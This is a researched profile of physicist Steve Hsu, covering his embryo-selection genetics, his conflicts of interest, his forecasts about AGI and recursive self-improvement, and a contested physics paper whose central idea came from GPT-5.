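# Steve Hsu on AGI, US–China AI competition and human intelligence

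## Who Steve Hsu is and the ideas his views rest on

Stephen Hsu, who publishes as Steve Hsu, is an American theoretical physicist at Michigan State University and a founder of companies in internet security, genetics and artificial intelligence. Outside physics, he writes and speaks mostly about the genetics of human intelligence, the approach of machines that match or surpass it, and the technological competition between the United States and China. He has done research in genetics and built products with AI, and he stands to gain from both industries.

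### From black holes to embryos

Hsu grew up in Ames, Iowa, graduated from Caltech at 19 and finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 1991. He then held posts at Harvard, Yale and the University of Oregon. His papers use quantum field theory, the mathematics behind particle physics, to study dark energy, black holes and the force that binds quarks together. *New Director's Experience a Plus for MSU* (Miller, 2012) called this work respected. Some of his more recent work examines whether the information that falls into a black hole survives when the hole evaporates.

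Hsu entered genetics through BGI, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute, a very large gene-sequencing centre in Shenzhen. He became a scientific adviser there and helped found its Cognitive Genomics Lab. In August 2012 the lab began searching the DNA of 1,600 people who had excelled as adolescents in an American talent study for common genetic variants associated with intelligence. Hsu (2013) argued in *Nature News* that one exceptional person gives about ten times the statistical power of a person picked at random. Daniel MacArthur, a geneticist at Massachusetts General Hospital, doubted that the study would yield much useful data. Hsu reposted the article on his blog and conceded in his comments that the search might find no significant variants. He added that his main motive was curiosity about how a genetic code of only gigabits produces a human brain.

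The field's later history supports the doubters on sample size. Alex Young, a statistical geneticist at UCLA, told Hsu in *Embryo Selection and Frontier Genomics with Dr. Alex Young* that genetic predictors of complex traits mostly lacked the power to be useful until collections on the scale of UK Biobank appeared, with hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Hsu's own group used UK Biobank data to build a predictor, published in 2017, that estimates adult height to within roughly an inch.

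Michigan State put Hsu in charge of its research in 2012. In June 2020 its graduate employees' union called for his removal, accusing him of scientific racism, sexism, eugenicist research and conflicts of interest, according to The State News' *Michigan State VP of Research Stephen Hsu resigns* (2020). He resigned from the post that month at the request of the president, who argued in Michigan State University's *Statement on resignation of Stephen Hsu* (2020) that people hear senior administrators as speaking for the whole university. Hsu (2020) called the charges false and the campaign a mob attack that would chill academic freedom. He counted more than 1,700 signatures on a petition supporting him, including those of the psychologist Steven Pinker and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

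He had been starting companies since 2000, when he took leave from Oregon to create SafeWeb, a service for browsing the internet anonymously. The security firm Symantec later bought it. Genomic Prediction, which he co-founded in 2017, tests embryos for couples undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Salzburg Global's *Stephen Hsu* describes Othram as a company that solves crimes with forensic DNA and genetic genealogy.

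Hsu and Tushar Sheth founded SuperFocus.ai, which sells AI tools to businesses, in 2020, according to DBusiness' *SuperFocus*. Its products attach a separate memory of trusted documents to a language model, so that the model looks up its answers and is less likely to invent them. The founders report 100 percent accuracy on college textbook questions, a figure that comes only from the company. After taking the product to call-centre operators in Manila, Hsu compared AI's effect on the Philippines to a tsunami closer to 600 feet than six.

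### Where he publishes, and what he has at stake

Hsu began his blog, Information Processing, on Google's Blogspot in 2004. In May 2024 he announced in *Information Processing (this blog) has moved to Substack!* that he would post only on Substack. He hosts the podcast Manifold, posts on X as @hsu_steve, and contributes to The Spectator. He has also made *Machine God*, a feature-length documentary, with the writer John Greer and the AI researcher Lei Huang. It is meant to explain existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. According to Manifund's *Machine God documentary film*, as of August 2026 the film was in post-production and its makers had submitted a rough cut to the Sundance and SXSW festivals.

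Hsu's papers, essays and podcast differ in reliability as evidence. A journal paper describes its data and methods, has passed peer review, and any corrections to it are public. Hsu chooses his words carefully in his essays, but nobody has to check them. He speaks unscripted on his podcast, Manifold, so a remark there may be a considered view, a guess, or politeness to a guest. The podcast is often the best record of what he currently believes, but it is much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true.

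Transcripts also introduce errors. The transcript of Hsu's conversation with Young gives the geneticist Augustine Kong's name as both "Augie Kung" and "Augi Kong". It also has a speaker label in the middle of a sentence, so the start of Young's answer appears to be Hsu's. That mistake is harmless in a chat about a colleague, but a similar one in a discussion of IQ, or of when AGI will arrive, could attribute a guest's view to Hsu.

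In October 2019, Hsu and four co-authors published genetic predictors for 16 diseases without disclosing that he was a shareholder and director of Genomic Prediction. Lello, Raben and colleagues (2019) added the disclosure the following month in *Author Correction*. The conflict-of-interest charge against Hsu in 2020 also concerned the company. Bird (2020), writing as president of the graduate union in *With Friends Like These*, alleged that Hsu had not followed the university's disclosure procedures about it. Genomic Prediction's announcement *Laurent C.A. Melchior Tellier Returns to Original Role as CEO* (2026) still places him on the board.

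When Hsu says embryo testing works or that parents will want it, he is talking about his own company's market. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) quote him as saying people would be interested in a tool that gave their child "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT".

His stake in AI is more spread out. Besides his involvement in SuperFocus.ai, he advises investment firms; TCV's *Steve Hsu* lists him as an executive adviser who joined in 2024. The notes to Hsu's *Machine God*, a podcast episode about the film, include a hiring notice for "some friends at Mechanize", a start-up that supplies leading AI laboratories. Someone in that position benefits if clients and investors expect AI to advance quickly. This doesn't refute his claims, but it is a reason to rely more on his data than on his judgement where the two can be separated.

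### The vocabulary of AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A single system that could both draft a contract and audit a company's books, without being rebuilt for each task, would be a fair candidate. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. It would outperform both the best living mathematician and the best chip designer. People set these thresholds differently, which is one reason forecasts of AGI are hard to compare.

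A possible route from the first to the second is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and test better versions of themselves and each generation speeds up the next. If one generation takes twelve months to produce its successor, and every successor works twice as fast, the next steps take six months, then three, and the endless series fits within two years. This calculation assumes that nothing else, such as a chip shortage or an experiment that takes a fixed time, delays the process.

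Most of the current argument concerns large language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), that reads and writes text in small units called tokens. A token may be a whole word or part of one, so "unhappiness" might split into "un", "happi" and "ness". Companies charge for their models by the token. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 90,000-word novel is about 120,000 tokens. At $2 per million tokens, having a model read it would cost 24 cents.

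Training begins with a large amount of text. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the passage begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of one quarter, the penalty is 2. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, which falls to 1 when the probability of "Paris" reaches one half. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and facts and gains some ability to reason, because all of these improve its predictions.

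In post-training, which comes next, engineers train the model further on, for example, worked solutions by experts, or have it attempt problems with checkable answers and adjust it to favour whatever led to success. A typical problem is a programming exercise with automatic tests. Mechanize, the start-up in Hsu's hiring notice, builds training environments for models, and its customers include top AI laboratories.

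A network's architecture is its layout, which fixes how information flows through it. Older recurrent networks processed a sentence one word at a time and lost much of the information along the way. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, lets each token in a language model draw directly on all the tokens before it. Hsu also uses the unrelated term "genetic architecture" to mean how many genetic variants influence a trait and how strongly.

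An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, so an American firm could run it on its own machines without sending DeepSeek any data. Users can access a closed model only through servers that its maker or the maker's partners control.

Chip controls are US and allied limits on selling China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In 2022, for instance, the US government began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell Chinese customers its A100 and H100 chips, then the usual choice for training large models. The Dutch government bars ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The US has revised its rules several times since 2022.

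### The vocabulary of genetics

Hsu states many of his claims about intelligence in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely a population spreads around its average. On IQ scales the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so a score of 130 is two SDs above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145, and one in 32,000 above 160.

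Small differences in wording matter a great deal at the top of the IQ scale. *Nature* described the talent-study volunteers in the BGI project as in the top 1 percent, and Hsu answered that they had scored at the one-in-10,000 level on the mathematics part of the SAT. Those thresholds correspond to IQs of about 135 and 156. Scores become unreliable at the far end of the scale, because a test maker who calibrates a test on a few thousand people will find almost nobody at 160.

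A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The 2024 review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* defines the version for disease as a count of the risk variants a person carries, each weighted by how strongly it goes with the disease. In symbols:

S = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (0, 1 or 2) and β is that variant's estimated effect. For example, if three variants change height by +2, +1 and −1 millimetres per copy, someone with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 millimetres above a person with none. Real scores can use many thousands of variants, and the hard part is estimating the βs. Hsu's group used the lasso, a statistical method that balances fit to the data against a penalty on the total size of the effects. The penalty shrinks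 most of the estimated effects to exactly zero, leaving the variants that clearly help the prediction.

The accuracy of such scores varies by trait and ancestry. In *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk*, a review Hsu co-wrote, Tellier, Eccles and colleagues (2021) report that people in the top 1 percent of scores for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, are about ten times as likely as usual to have it. Their height score identifies the taller of two brothers roughly 80 percent of the time when the brothers differ by two inches or more. They also warn that a score becomes less accurate as people's ancestry becomes more distant from that of the population used to build it.

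Genetic scores for education have another weakness. Young told Hsu that when Kong tested one within families, where chance decides which of a parent's two copies of each gene a child inherits, its association with education fell by roughly half. So part of the association across a population seems to reflect something about families that a child's own DNA does not account for.

Embryo selection here means using polygenic scores to choose which IVF embryo to implant. A typical cycle yields four or five viable embryos. A clinic removes a few cells from each, a laboratory reads their DNA, and software computes the scores. Tellier and colleagues cite an estimate that picking the embryo with the lowest schizophrenia score out of five cuts the risk by about half. For an ordinary couple, the risk would fall from about 1 percent to half a percent. In families with a history of the illness, the starting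 risk is 11 percent, so the same proportional cut would lower it by more than five percentage points.

Genomic Prediction tests embryos for diseases and chromosomal abnormalities and gives each one an overall health score. Among its competitors, Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics predicts eye colour and left-handedness, according to Michigan Public (2026).

### His three positions

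In his 2015 Nautilus essay *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, Hsu argued that genetically enhanced people and machine intelligence will each speed up the other's progress. He believes AI that can improve itself is near. He also believes American chip controls will not keep China from the frontier of AI, and supports this view partly with what he has seen on his travels there.

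## Hsu's case that genetic enhancement and AI will advance together

Nautilus published Hsu's essay on August 31, 2015. Neural networks had recently begun to beat people at recognising images, and the transformer was still two years away. Hsu argued that AI was harder to build than its developers thought, and that completing it would take smarter people.

### The argument of the 2015 essay

Hsu begins by treating the creation of AI as a search for an intelligent program. Only a tiny fraction of the programs a computer could run would behave intelligently, and nobody knows where to find them. Evolution found the human brain by brute force, with trillions of organisms competing over billions of years. Engineers can't run a search on that scale, so they need insight to narrow it.

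Hsu therefore distrusted the experts of the day. In a survey he cites, they predicted human-level AI around 2050 and superhuman AI less than 30 years later. He thought living among intelligent beings had made them underestimate how hard intelligence is to create. He compared them to islanders who find Second World War wreckage and think they could make an aluminium propeller.

Hsu also suspected that some fields were already becoming too hard even for minds like those of Alan Turing and John von Neumann, two of the handful of people who led the computer revolution. He quoted the linguist Noam Chomsky, who said in 1983 that the brightest MIT students were leaving physics for biology, where an intelligent human could still make discoveries. Neural networks looked to Hsu like another such field, because researchers tuned them by trial and error and could not explain the results. He wrote that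 someone might stumble on a good design, but he found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding.

Hsu's solution was genetic enhancement. Thousands of variants each slightly influence cognitive ability, and he estimated that improving all of them at once would raise it by "very roughly" 100 standard deviations. He expected embryo editing for this purpose to have begun by 2050. He argued that smarter people would invent better machine learning, which would decode the genome faster and so make even smarter people possible. Hsu was already using machine learning to build genetic predictors, and he offered that work as an early example of this feedback loop. He thought enhanced humans would drive events for the next century, though machines might eventually surpass them, and that ordinary people would no longer be able to follow what was happening.

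### Where the 100 standard deviations come from

The calculation appears in lecture notes by Hsu (2014), *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose that 10,000 variants raise intelligence, all by the same amount, and that half of people carry each one. The number a person carries then behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses:

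- average: 10,000 × ½ = 5,000
- standard deviation: √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50
- best possible genome: 10,000, which is 5,000 above average
- distance from the average: 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 SD

A person with all N favourable variants would be √N standard deviations (SD) above average, or 100 SD for 10,000 variants. The figure is so large because favourable and unfavourable variants mostly cancel in any one person, so living people are all close to the middle of what is possible. Hsu puts von Neumann at about 6 SD above average, which in this model means he would have had 5,300 of the 10,000 favourable variants. The chance of one person getting all 10,000 by luck is one in 2 to the power 10,000, a number more than 3,000 digits long, so the fact that no such person has ever lived is not evidence against the calculation. Taken literally, 100 SD above average is an IQ of 1,600, though the essay says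 "over 1,000".

The possible gain depends on how common the variants are. Hsu's own data suggested that the variants that matter are mostly rare and harmful. In his example, each harmful variant has a frequency of one in ten. The average person then carries 1,000 of them, with a standard deviation of 30, so removing them all gains about 33 SD. Hsu's own account of the genetics therefore supports about a third of the headline number, which would still put someone far beyond any human who has lived.

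Hsu was also unsure how many variants there are. His group compared pairs of people in a sample of several thousand and estimated that each SD of difference in height or ability went with about 40 extra DNA differences, which implies roughly 10,000 variants. But the method's noise was 50 to 100 differences, larger than the signal, so he treated the result mainly as an upper bound. The estimate has held up well for height. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) reported 12,111 independent variants in a study of 5.4 million people.

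### Whether the effects keep adding up

The derivation assumes that each variant has the same effect regardless of the rest of the genome. This is a good approximation among living people. Hsu cites IQ correlations of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart, 0.47 for full siblings raised together and 0.05 for adoptive siblings, which roughly match the share of genes each pair has in common. He also explains why interactions between variants should be hard to see. If two variants each have a frequency of one in ten, they occur together only about one time in a hundred, so any interaction between them adds little to the differences between people. Young, the UCLA geneticist, began his career hoping that interactions would be important. He told Hsu that the simple additive model seems to explain nearly all the inherited variation in height, although interactions among three or more genes do matter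 in laboratory yeast.

All of that evidence comes from people within a few SD of the average. The best possible genome would combine thousands of changes that nobody has carried together, and interactions among them that are too rare to measure today could dominate the result. The same arithmetic would predict a person nearly nine metres tall, because height also depends on some 10,000 variants and one SD is about 7 centimetres.

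Hsu's best reply comes from breeding. Scientists have selected maize for oil content for more than 100 generations, and the high-oil and low-oil lines now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm hens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild hens. So ordinary genetic variation can carry a population well outside its old range. But breeders pushed the two maize lines in opposite directions, so neither moved the full 32 standard deviations. Breeders also grow every generation and discard the failures, a check that would be missing if someone wrote an extreme human genome in one step.

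Another worry is that a change that helps intelligence might harm health, because some variants affect several traits at once (pleiotropy). In The Latecomer's October 2023 interview *The Future of Intelligence*, Hsu called this the most overblown concern among specialists. He argued that the genome has so many positions that one can improve one trait without necessarily damaging another. This is a reasonable defence of modest changes, because an editor can leave out any variant with a known side effect. It is much weaker for the 100 SD genome, which needs every favourable variant.

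Editing on that scale is also well beyond current technology. CRISPR, the standard gene-editing tool, still makes unwanted changes elsewhere in the genome. Predictors also often rely on a marker that sits near the causal variant, and changing the marker may do nothing. "Prediction only requires correlation," Hsu told The Latecomer. "Manipulation requires a causal map." In a July 2025 question-and-answer session, he described start-ups that hope to edit stem cells in a dish, discard those with editing errors and turn the rest into eggs or embryos. He said that aggressive editing would still need better tools and more knowledge of which variants are causal.

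### The million-genome forecast

In the essay, Hsu made a testable forecast that the power of genetic prediction would jump at about one million genomes, within about a decade.

He based this on compressed sensing, the mathematical theory behind his group's lasso method. A genome has millions of positions where people differ, and a naive analysis would need more people than positions. The theory shows that far fewer people are enough if most positions have no effect on the trait. The number needed grows mainly with s, the number of variants that affect the trait, and only slowly with the number of positions tested. Hsu estimated that about 30 people per variant are needed when genes account for half the variation in a trait, and used 100 per variant as his general rule. For s = 10,000, these figures give a threshold of 300,000 to one million people. Lasso recovers nearly all the relevant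 variants at once when the sample passes the threshold, but cannot reliably separate them from noise before then.

In 2014 Hsu expected the data needed to predict height to be available within five years, and the data for cognitive ability perhaps within ten. He thought a good predictor might capture 60 or 70 percent of the variation and estimate a person's IQ to within about 8 points.

Height prediction came when Hsu had expected it. His group's 2017 predictor, trained on nearly half a million UK Biobank volunteers, captured about 40 percent of the variation in height, and its predictions correlated at about 0.65 with people's actual heights. Yengo and colleagues had more than ten times as many people and also reached about 40 percent. That plateau fits Hsu's idea that a threshold had already been crossed, though accuracy levelled off lower than he had hoped.

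Mental traits have been harder to predict. The method that captured 40 percent of the variation in height captured about 9 percent for years of education. Lee, Wedow and colleagues (2018) studied 1.1 million people, and their score explained 11 to 13 percent of the variation in education and 7 to 10 percent in cognitive performance. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied 3 million people and reached 12 to 16 percent for education, so accuracy rose gradually, with no sudden jump at a million people.

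Hsu can fairly answer that years of schooling are a poor measure of intelligence, and that his forecast assumed good test scores. Nobody has assembled a million genomes with such scores. In July 2025 Hsu said the closest attempt was by the geneticist Abdel Abdellaoui and colleagues. About 200,000 UK Biobank participants had taken a two-minute reasoning test of about a dozen questions, and the team estimated scores for another 300,000 from information such as their education and social status. The resulting predictor explained about 16 percent of the variation in test scores, a correlation of 0.4. The test is also unreliable. When people retake it, their two scores correlate at only 0.6 or 0.7, compared with more than 0.9 for a good IQ test.

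Hsu still wants the full experiment, in which one or two million people would take a half-hour test, and thinks it would cost tens of millions of dollars. But he now expects a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6, or perhaps a little higher. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so this range means 25 to 36 percent, about half of what he suggested in 2014. The decade he allowed has passed, but the precise version of his forecast has not been tested for intelligence, and the education studies give some reason to doubt it.

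### What embryo selection can deliver

Couples who want a cleverer child today can only choose among the embryos they have. The expected gain in IQ points over an average embryo of theirs is approximately:

gain = k × r × 15 ÷ √2

Here r is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ, and k is how far the best of n random draws lies above the average, in SDs. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The √2 is there because siblings' scores spread less widely than those of unrelated people. The formula gives these gains:

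| Embryos | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 (perfect prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | 6 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| 20 | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 7 points | 13 points | 27 points |

Even an impossible combination of 100 embryos and a flawless polygenic score would yield a gain of less than 2 SD. Hsu accepts this, saying that picking the best of a hundred embryos would greatly benefit a family but would not necessarily produce anyone near von Neumann.

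In the first careful estimate, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) put the average gain from embryo selection at only about 2.5 IQ points with the polygenic scores then available. They also found that the gain rises very slowly as a couple adds embryos and faster as the scores become more accurate.

Firms now claim to have better predictors of IQ. At the end of 2025 Hsu reported that Herasight had announced a predictor that correlates with IQ at about 0.5, and that its simulations showed a gain of five to ten IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. In 2026 Young, who works with the company, told Hsu that a couple of European ancestry with 20 embryos could gain up to about nine points on average. He had not expected such a strong predictor from the data available.

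These claims agree with the formula, so the doubt is about r. Hsu noted that the 0.5 appeared only in a company white paper and that no other group had replicated it. Correcting Abdellaoui's 0.4 for the unreliability of the short test gives almost exactly 0.5, which gives the figure some support. But a score can predict less well within a family, and embryo selection chooses among siblings. If Herasight's score lost as much predictive power as the education score that Kong tested, the values in the table's middle column would fall to those in the left-hand column, and selecting from the four or five embryos of a typical cycle would yield about three points. Hsu has a stake here as well, since Herasight sometimes uses embryo data from his own company, Genomic Prediction.

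Turley and colleagues raised the within-family problem in *Problems with Using Polygenic Scores to Select Embryos* (2021), before Herasight made its claims. They also noted that selecting for one trait can unintentionally select for an unwanted one. In a conversation with Young, Hsu said the science in this paper was sound but presented too negatively, and he said the same about the work of Shai Carmi, a co-author of the 2019 study. Independent tests of the newer scores will take time.

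### Objections to choosing, and attitudes in Asia

Many opponents would object even if the scores were perfect. Radiolab raised the charge that Hsu is reviving the eugenic idea that some people may decide who is fit to exist. He replied that "nobody here is trying to optimize one specific trait or number" and that the aim is to avoid outcomes most people agree are bad. That fairly describes screening for disease, but it doesn't answer the charge against the Nautilus essay, whose argument depends on raising one trait as far as possible.

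Hsu takes inequality more seriously. He told The Latecomer that enhancement could create a "breakaway elite." Better food and schools could erase the old aristocracy's advantages, he said, but not this elite's. His remedy, proposed in 2014, is for countries to offer the technology through national health care to anyone who wants it. He concedes that some people would refuse it and many in poorer countries could not afford it, and he expects human populations to start diverging within a couple of hundred years. Wider access would not satisfy every objector. James Lee, a geneticist who taught Hsu much of the subject, came to oppose embryo selection on moral grounds. Hsu and Young both regard his position as coherent.

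Hsu thinks Asian societies will hesitate less over genetic enhancement. He told The Latecomer that Asian people generally worry less about it and tend to leave such choices to parents. At the end of 2025 he predicted fast growth in East and South Asia, where he sees no cultural resistance. His laboratory had just helped build predictors for people of Han Chinese ancestry from more than half a million genomes. He said Genomic Prediction might offer selection for intelligence or height in a society that strongly approved of it. He may be right about parents, but he offered only his impression, with no survey of Asian opinion. The Chinese state has been stricter. In 2019 a court jailed He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies.

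### Children grow up slowly

The essay's argument ultimately depends on speed. If a clinic implanted the first heavily edited embryo in 2030, the child would be ready to do research in the late 2050s. Hsu (2026) calls six to nine months "sort of like a lifetime" in AI. At one new generation of models every nine months, about 36 generations would be released before the child finished a doctorate.

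Hsu responded to the objection in 2015 by arguing that genomics would advance rapidly too, and that ethics would limit how freely people could tinker with a machine once it had memories and a sense of free will. But enhanced children would still take years to grow up, however fast genomics advanced, and AI companies still replace their models within months.

The other half of the loop, in which better machine learning speeds up genetics, is also weaker than the essay suggests. Hsu now says that genetic prediction has good algorithms and plenty of computing power but lacks data. Better algorithms can't supply the missing data, such as IQ scores for a million people who were never tested.

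Hsu has changed his mind about much of this, though he has not formally retracted the essay. In 2023 he agreed with The Latecomer that AI "may outstrip progress in genomics", and said that working daily with language models had changed his expectations about AGI. In July 2025 he predicted that AGI would arrive in a form ordinary people would recognise in five to ten years, much sooner than the experts he had once thought overconfident had predicted. He now thinks significant recursive self-improvement is possible within a year or two. He also describes laboratories improving their models through a "brute force-ish" process of preparing ever more training examples, the kind of steady progress without deep understanding that he had found hard to imagine in 2015. He still believes that genetics can make people far more intelligent, but he now thinks machines may take over most scientific research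 within a century, and that how long humans keep up will depend on whether anyone can make those machines share human aims.

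## When Hsu expects self-improving AI, and whether he fears it

Hsu gave up his 2015 doubts about AI in stages and made some poor guesses along the way. In a 2023 podcast with three engineers from SuperFocus.ai, he said that when ChatGPT was new he had felt sorry for university computer scientists, who could not match OpenAI's spending. Within months Meta had released powerful models for anyone to build on, and he had almost reversed his view. He also suspected that new ways of shrinking models might destroy the demand investors expected for Nvidia's chips, and suggested that early buyers of the stock might take some profits. Nvidia, then worth about $1 trillion, passed $4 trillion two years later.

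By late 2025 Hsu was using language models in his own physics research. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he wrote that the models do not understand physics as people do, but that he expected them to become more and more like autonomous researchers. In a solo episode of Manifold in July 2026, he said we could see "some really significant RSI [recursive self-improvement] activity in the next year or two". This need not conflict with his 2025 forecast of AGI in five to ten years, because a model could become good at improving AI before it could do most other intellectual work.

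### Why he thinks it is close

AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, perhaps 90 percent or more by Hsu's estimate. He gives this little weight as a step towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), because writing the program that trains a large language model faster would barely help. That program may be only a few hundred lines long, since it calls on existing libraries and most of the work is multiplying matrices.

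Training data is a more serious constraint. Hsu believes that models have improved at mathematics and physics mainly through post-training on worked solutions, which laboratories pay professors and postdocs to write. In the notice that opens the same episode, Mechanize offers $300,000 a year to someone who can devise puzzles that models can't yet solve. Models might eventually produce such material themselves by working with software such as Mathematica, which does algebra, or Lean, which checks proofs, and learning from the correct results.

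Hsu thinks architecture also limits models. He says the best possible network could be ten or a hundred times better than today's with the same computing budget, though he gives no calculation. Finding it would take the skills of a physicist or mathematician, who reasons about how a system behaves, forms a hypothesis and tests it. Hsu therefore watches how well models do research in those fields. A good enough model could propose a change to its own design, try it in a small network of perhaps 8 billion parameters, and build it into its successor if it worked.

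The model could make progress without a brilliant new idea, because published research contains many ideas that nobody has tried together. Ten options for one part of a network, 20 for another and 30 for a third make 6,000 combinations. The laboratories can't test them all, but a model could pick out the promising ones. If recursive self-improvement began, Hsu would expect benchmark scores to rise faster and faster while people contributed less and less.

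### DeepSeek's hyper-connections

Hsu thinks a model might soon make discoveries like manifold-constrained hyper-connections, a DeepSeek technique. He chose this example because DeepSeek publishes its methods, while the leading American laboratories keep theirs secret.

In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to what it received:

output = x + F(x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer and F(x) is what the layer computes from it. The original signal passes through intact, so later layers can still use it. Hyper-connections, which Hsu credits to ByteDance, widen this single channel into several, usually four. At each layer, a small matrix learned in training mixes the channels. Hsu compares the extra capacity to working memory.

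The effects of these matrices multiply across layers. If each of 80 layers amplifies a signal by 10 percent, the signal grows about 2,000-fold. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* amplification of up to 3,000-fold in a 27-billion-parameter model, and its training became unstable after about 12,000 steps.

Hsu said that DeepSeek solved this by making the squared norm of every row and column equal one, which means that the squares of the entries add up to 1. The actual rule is that no entry may be negative and that the entries themselves add up to 1 in each row and column. A small example with two channels, each carrying a signal of 1, shows why the difference matters:

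- **Hsu's version:** a matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) satisfies the rule, but turns each signal into 1.4. After ten layers it is almost 30 times its original size.
- **DeepSeek's version:** a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) leaves each signal at 1, however many layers there are.

Under DeepSeek's rule, each output is a weighted average of the inputs, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The software enforces this approximately by rescaling the columns and rows in turn 20 times. This cut the largest amplification from about 3,000 to 1.6. The resulting model beat an ordinary one on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues tried. On one set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored 51.0 percent, compared with 43.8 percent for the ordinary model. It took 6.7 percent longer to train.

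DeepSeek's V4 models use the same rule, along with a redesigned attention mechanism. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model needs 27 percent of its predecessor's computation per token when it handles a million tokens of text. That supports Hsu's belief that better architectures can still bring large gains.

Hsu's mistake about the matrices doesn't affect his argument, but the history of the technique weakens it somewhat. Hyper-connections had looked promising, but the risk of instability grew with the size of the model, so someone testing the original idea on a model with 8 billion parameters might have missed the problem. An AI that redesigned itself would also have to test its best ideas in large training runs, which are slow and expensive however clever the designer is.

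### Teams of agents

Hsu also suspects that large teams of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, may suddenly show abilities that no single model has. He calls this a possible phase transition and cites the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different", about the surprising behaviour of atoms in huge numbers. He also compares such teams to the Manhattan Project, where theorists, engineers and experimenters built something that none of them could have built alone.

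He says nobody knows whether this will happen, partly because big teams take so long to test. So far, he reports, performance rises steadily as a team gets more agents and more time. Teams can do enormous jobs, such as the one described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026), in which dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of a 15,000-page proof. But to find an abrupt change, someone would have to give the same task to teams of many different sizes.

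### The paper whose main idea came from GPT-5

Hsu tried a simple version of this teamwork in October 2025. He had asked GPT-5 about a paper he co-wrote in 2014, to test how well it understood a subject he knew deeply. It gave what he considered a perfect summary and proposed a new line of research. He pursued the idea with GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, using one model instance to generate each step and a separate one to look for mistakes.

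Hsu submitted the result to *Physics Letters B* under his own name and disclosed the source of the main idea only after the journal had accepted it. In the acknowledgements of *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), he wrote that he had used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". Few readers would guess from this that the central idea was GPT-5's. OpenAI's Greg Brockman promoted the paper as a milestone. Hsu mentioned in a later interview that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was an early investor in one of Hsu's companies.

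The paper is about whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without violating relativity. In a nonlinear version, unlike in standard quantum theory, the law that governs how a system changes depends on the system's current state. In relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the order of some distant events, so a theory must give the same answer whichever order one uses.

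GPT-5 suggested testing this with a method that the physicists Tomonaga and Schwinger developed in the 1940s, which moves the state forward in time a little at one place, then a little at another. If two places are too far apart for light to pass between them, updating them in either order must give the same result. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories generally fail this test.

Oppenheim (2025) objected in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* that the test detects the wrong thing. Even a linear theory fails if it lets distant places influence each other directly, while a nonlinear theory by Steven Weinberg passes. Yet Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown around 1990 that Weinberg's theory conflicts with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles, with "up" counted as +1 and "down" as −1. Bob's particle is equally likely to be either,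 so its average is 0. Once Alice measures hers and finds it up, his must be down, and the average becomes −1. In Weinberg's theory, the law governing Bob's particle includes this average, so Alice's measurement instantly changes how his distant particle behaves. GPT-5's test ignores entanglement.

Hsu noticed that Weinberg's theory passes the test, but argued that nonlinear change eventually destroys an assumption the test relies on. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, found mistakes in that step and called the paper's central claim incorrect. Oppenheim and Diósi disagree about whether a theory that passes is compatible with relativity, but both reject the argument Hsu used to rule out Weinberg's theory.

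Hsu answered in the comments under Oppenheim's *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He pointed out that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that one recent model fails his conditions. He suggested that the conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. In July 2026 he still believed the paper was "all correct" and blamed the hostility on AI's part in it. That does not answer Diósi, who objected to the mathematics and had corresponded with Hsu about it.

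Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none found the error without explicit prompting. A second model is a poor check if it misses the same errors as the first. Hsu knew the risk, and told readers that using AI was like working with a "brilliant but unreliable genius", as The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reported. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes taking Claude through more than 110 drafts of a paper. He found it fast, but so sloppy that only an expert could judge its work.

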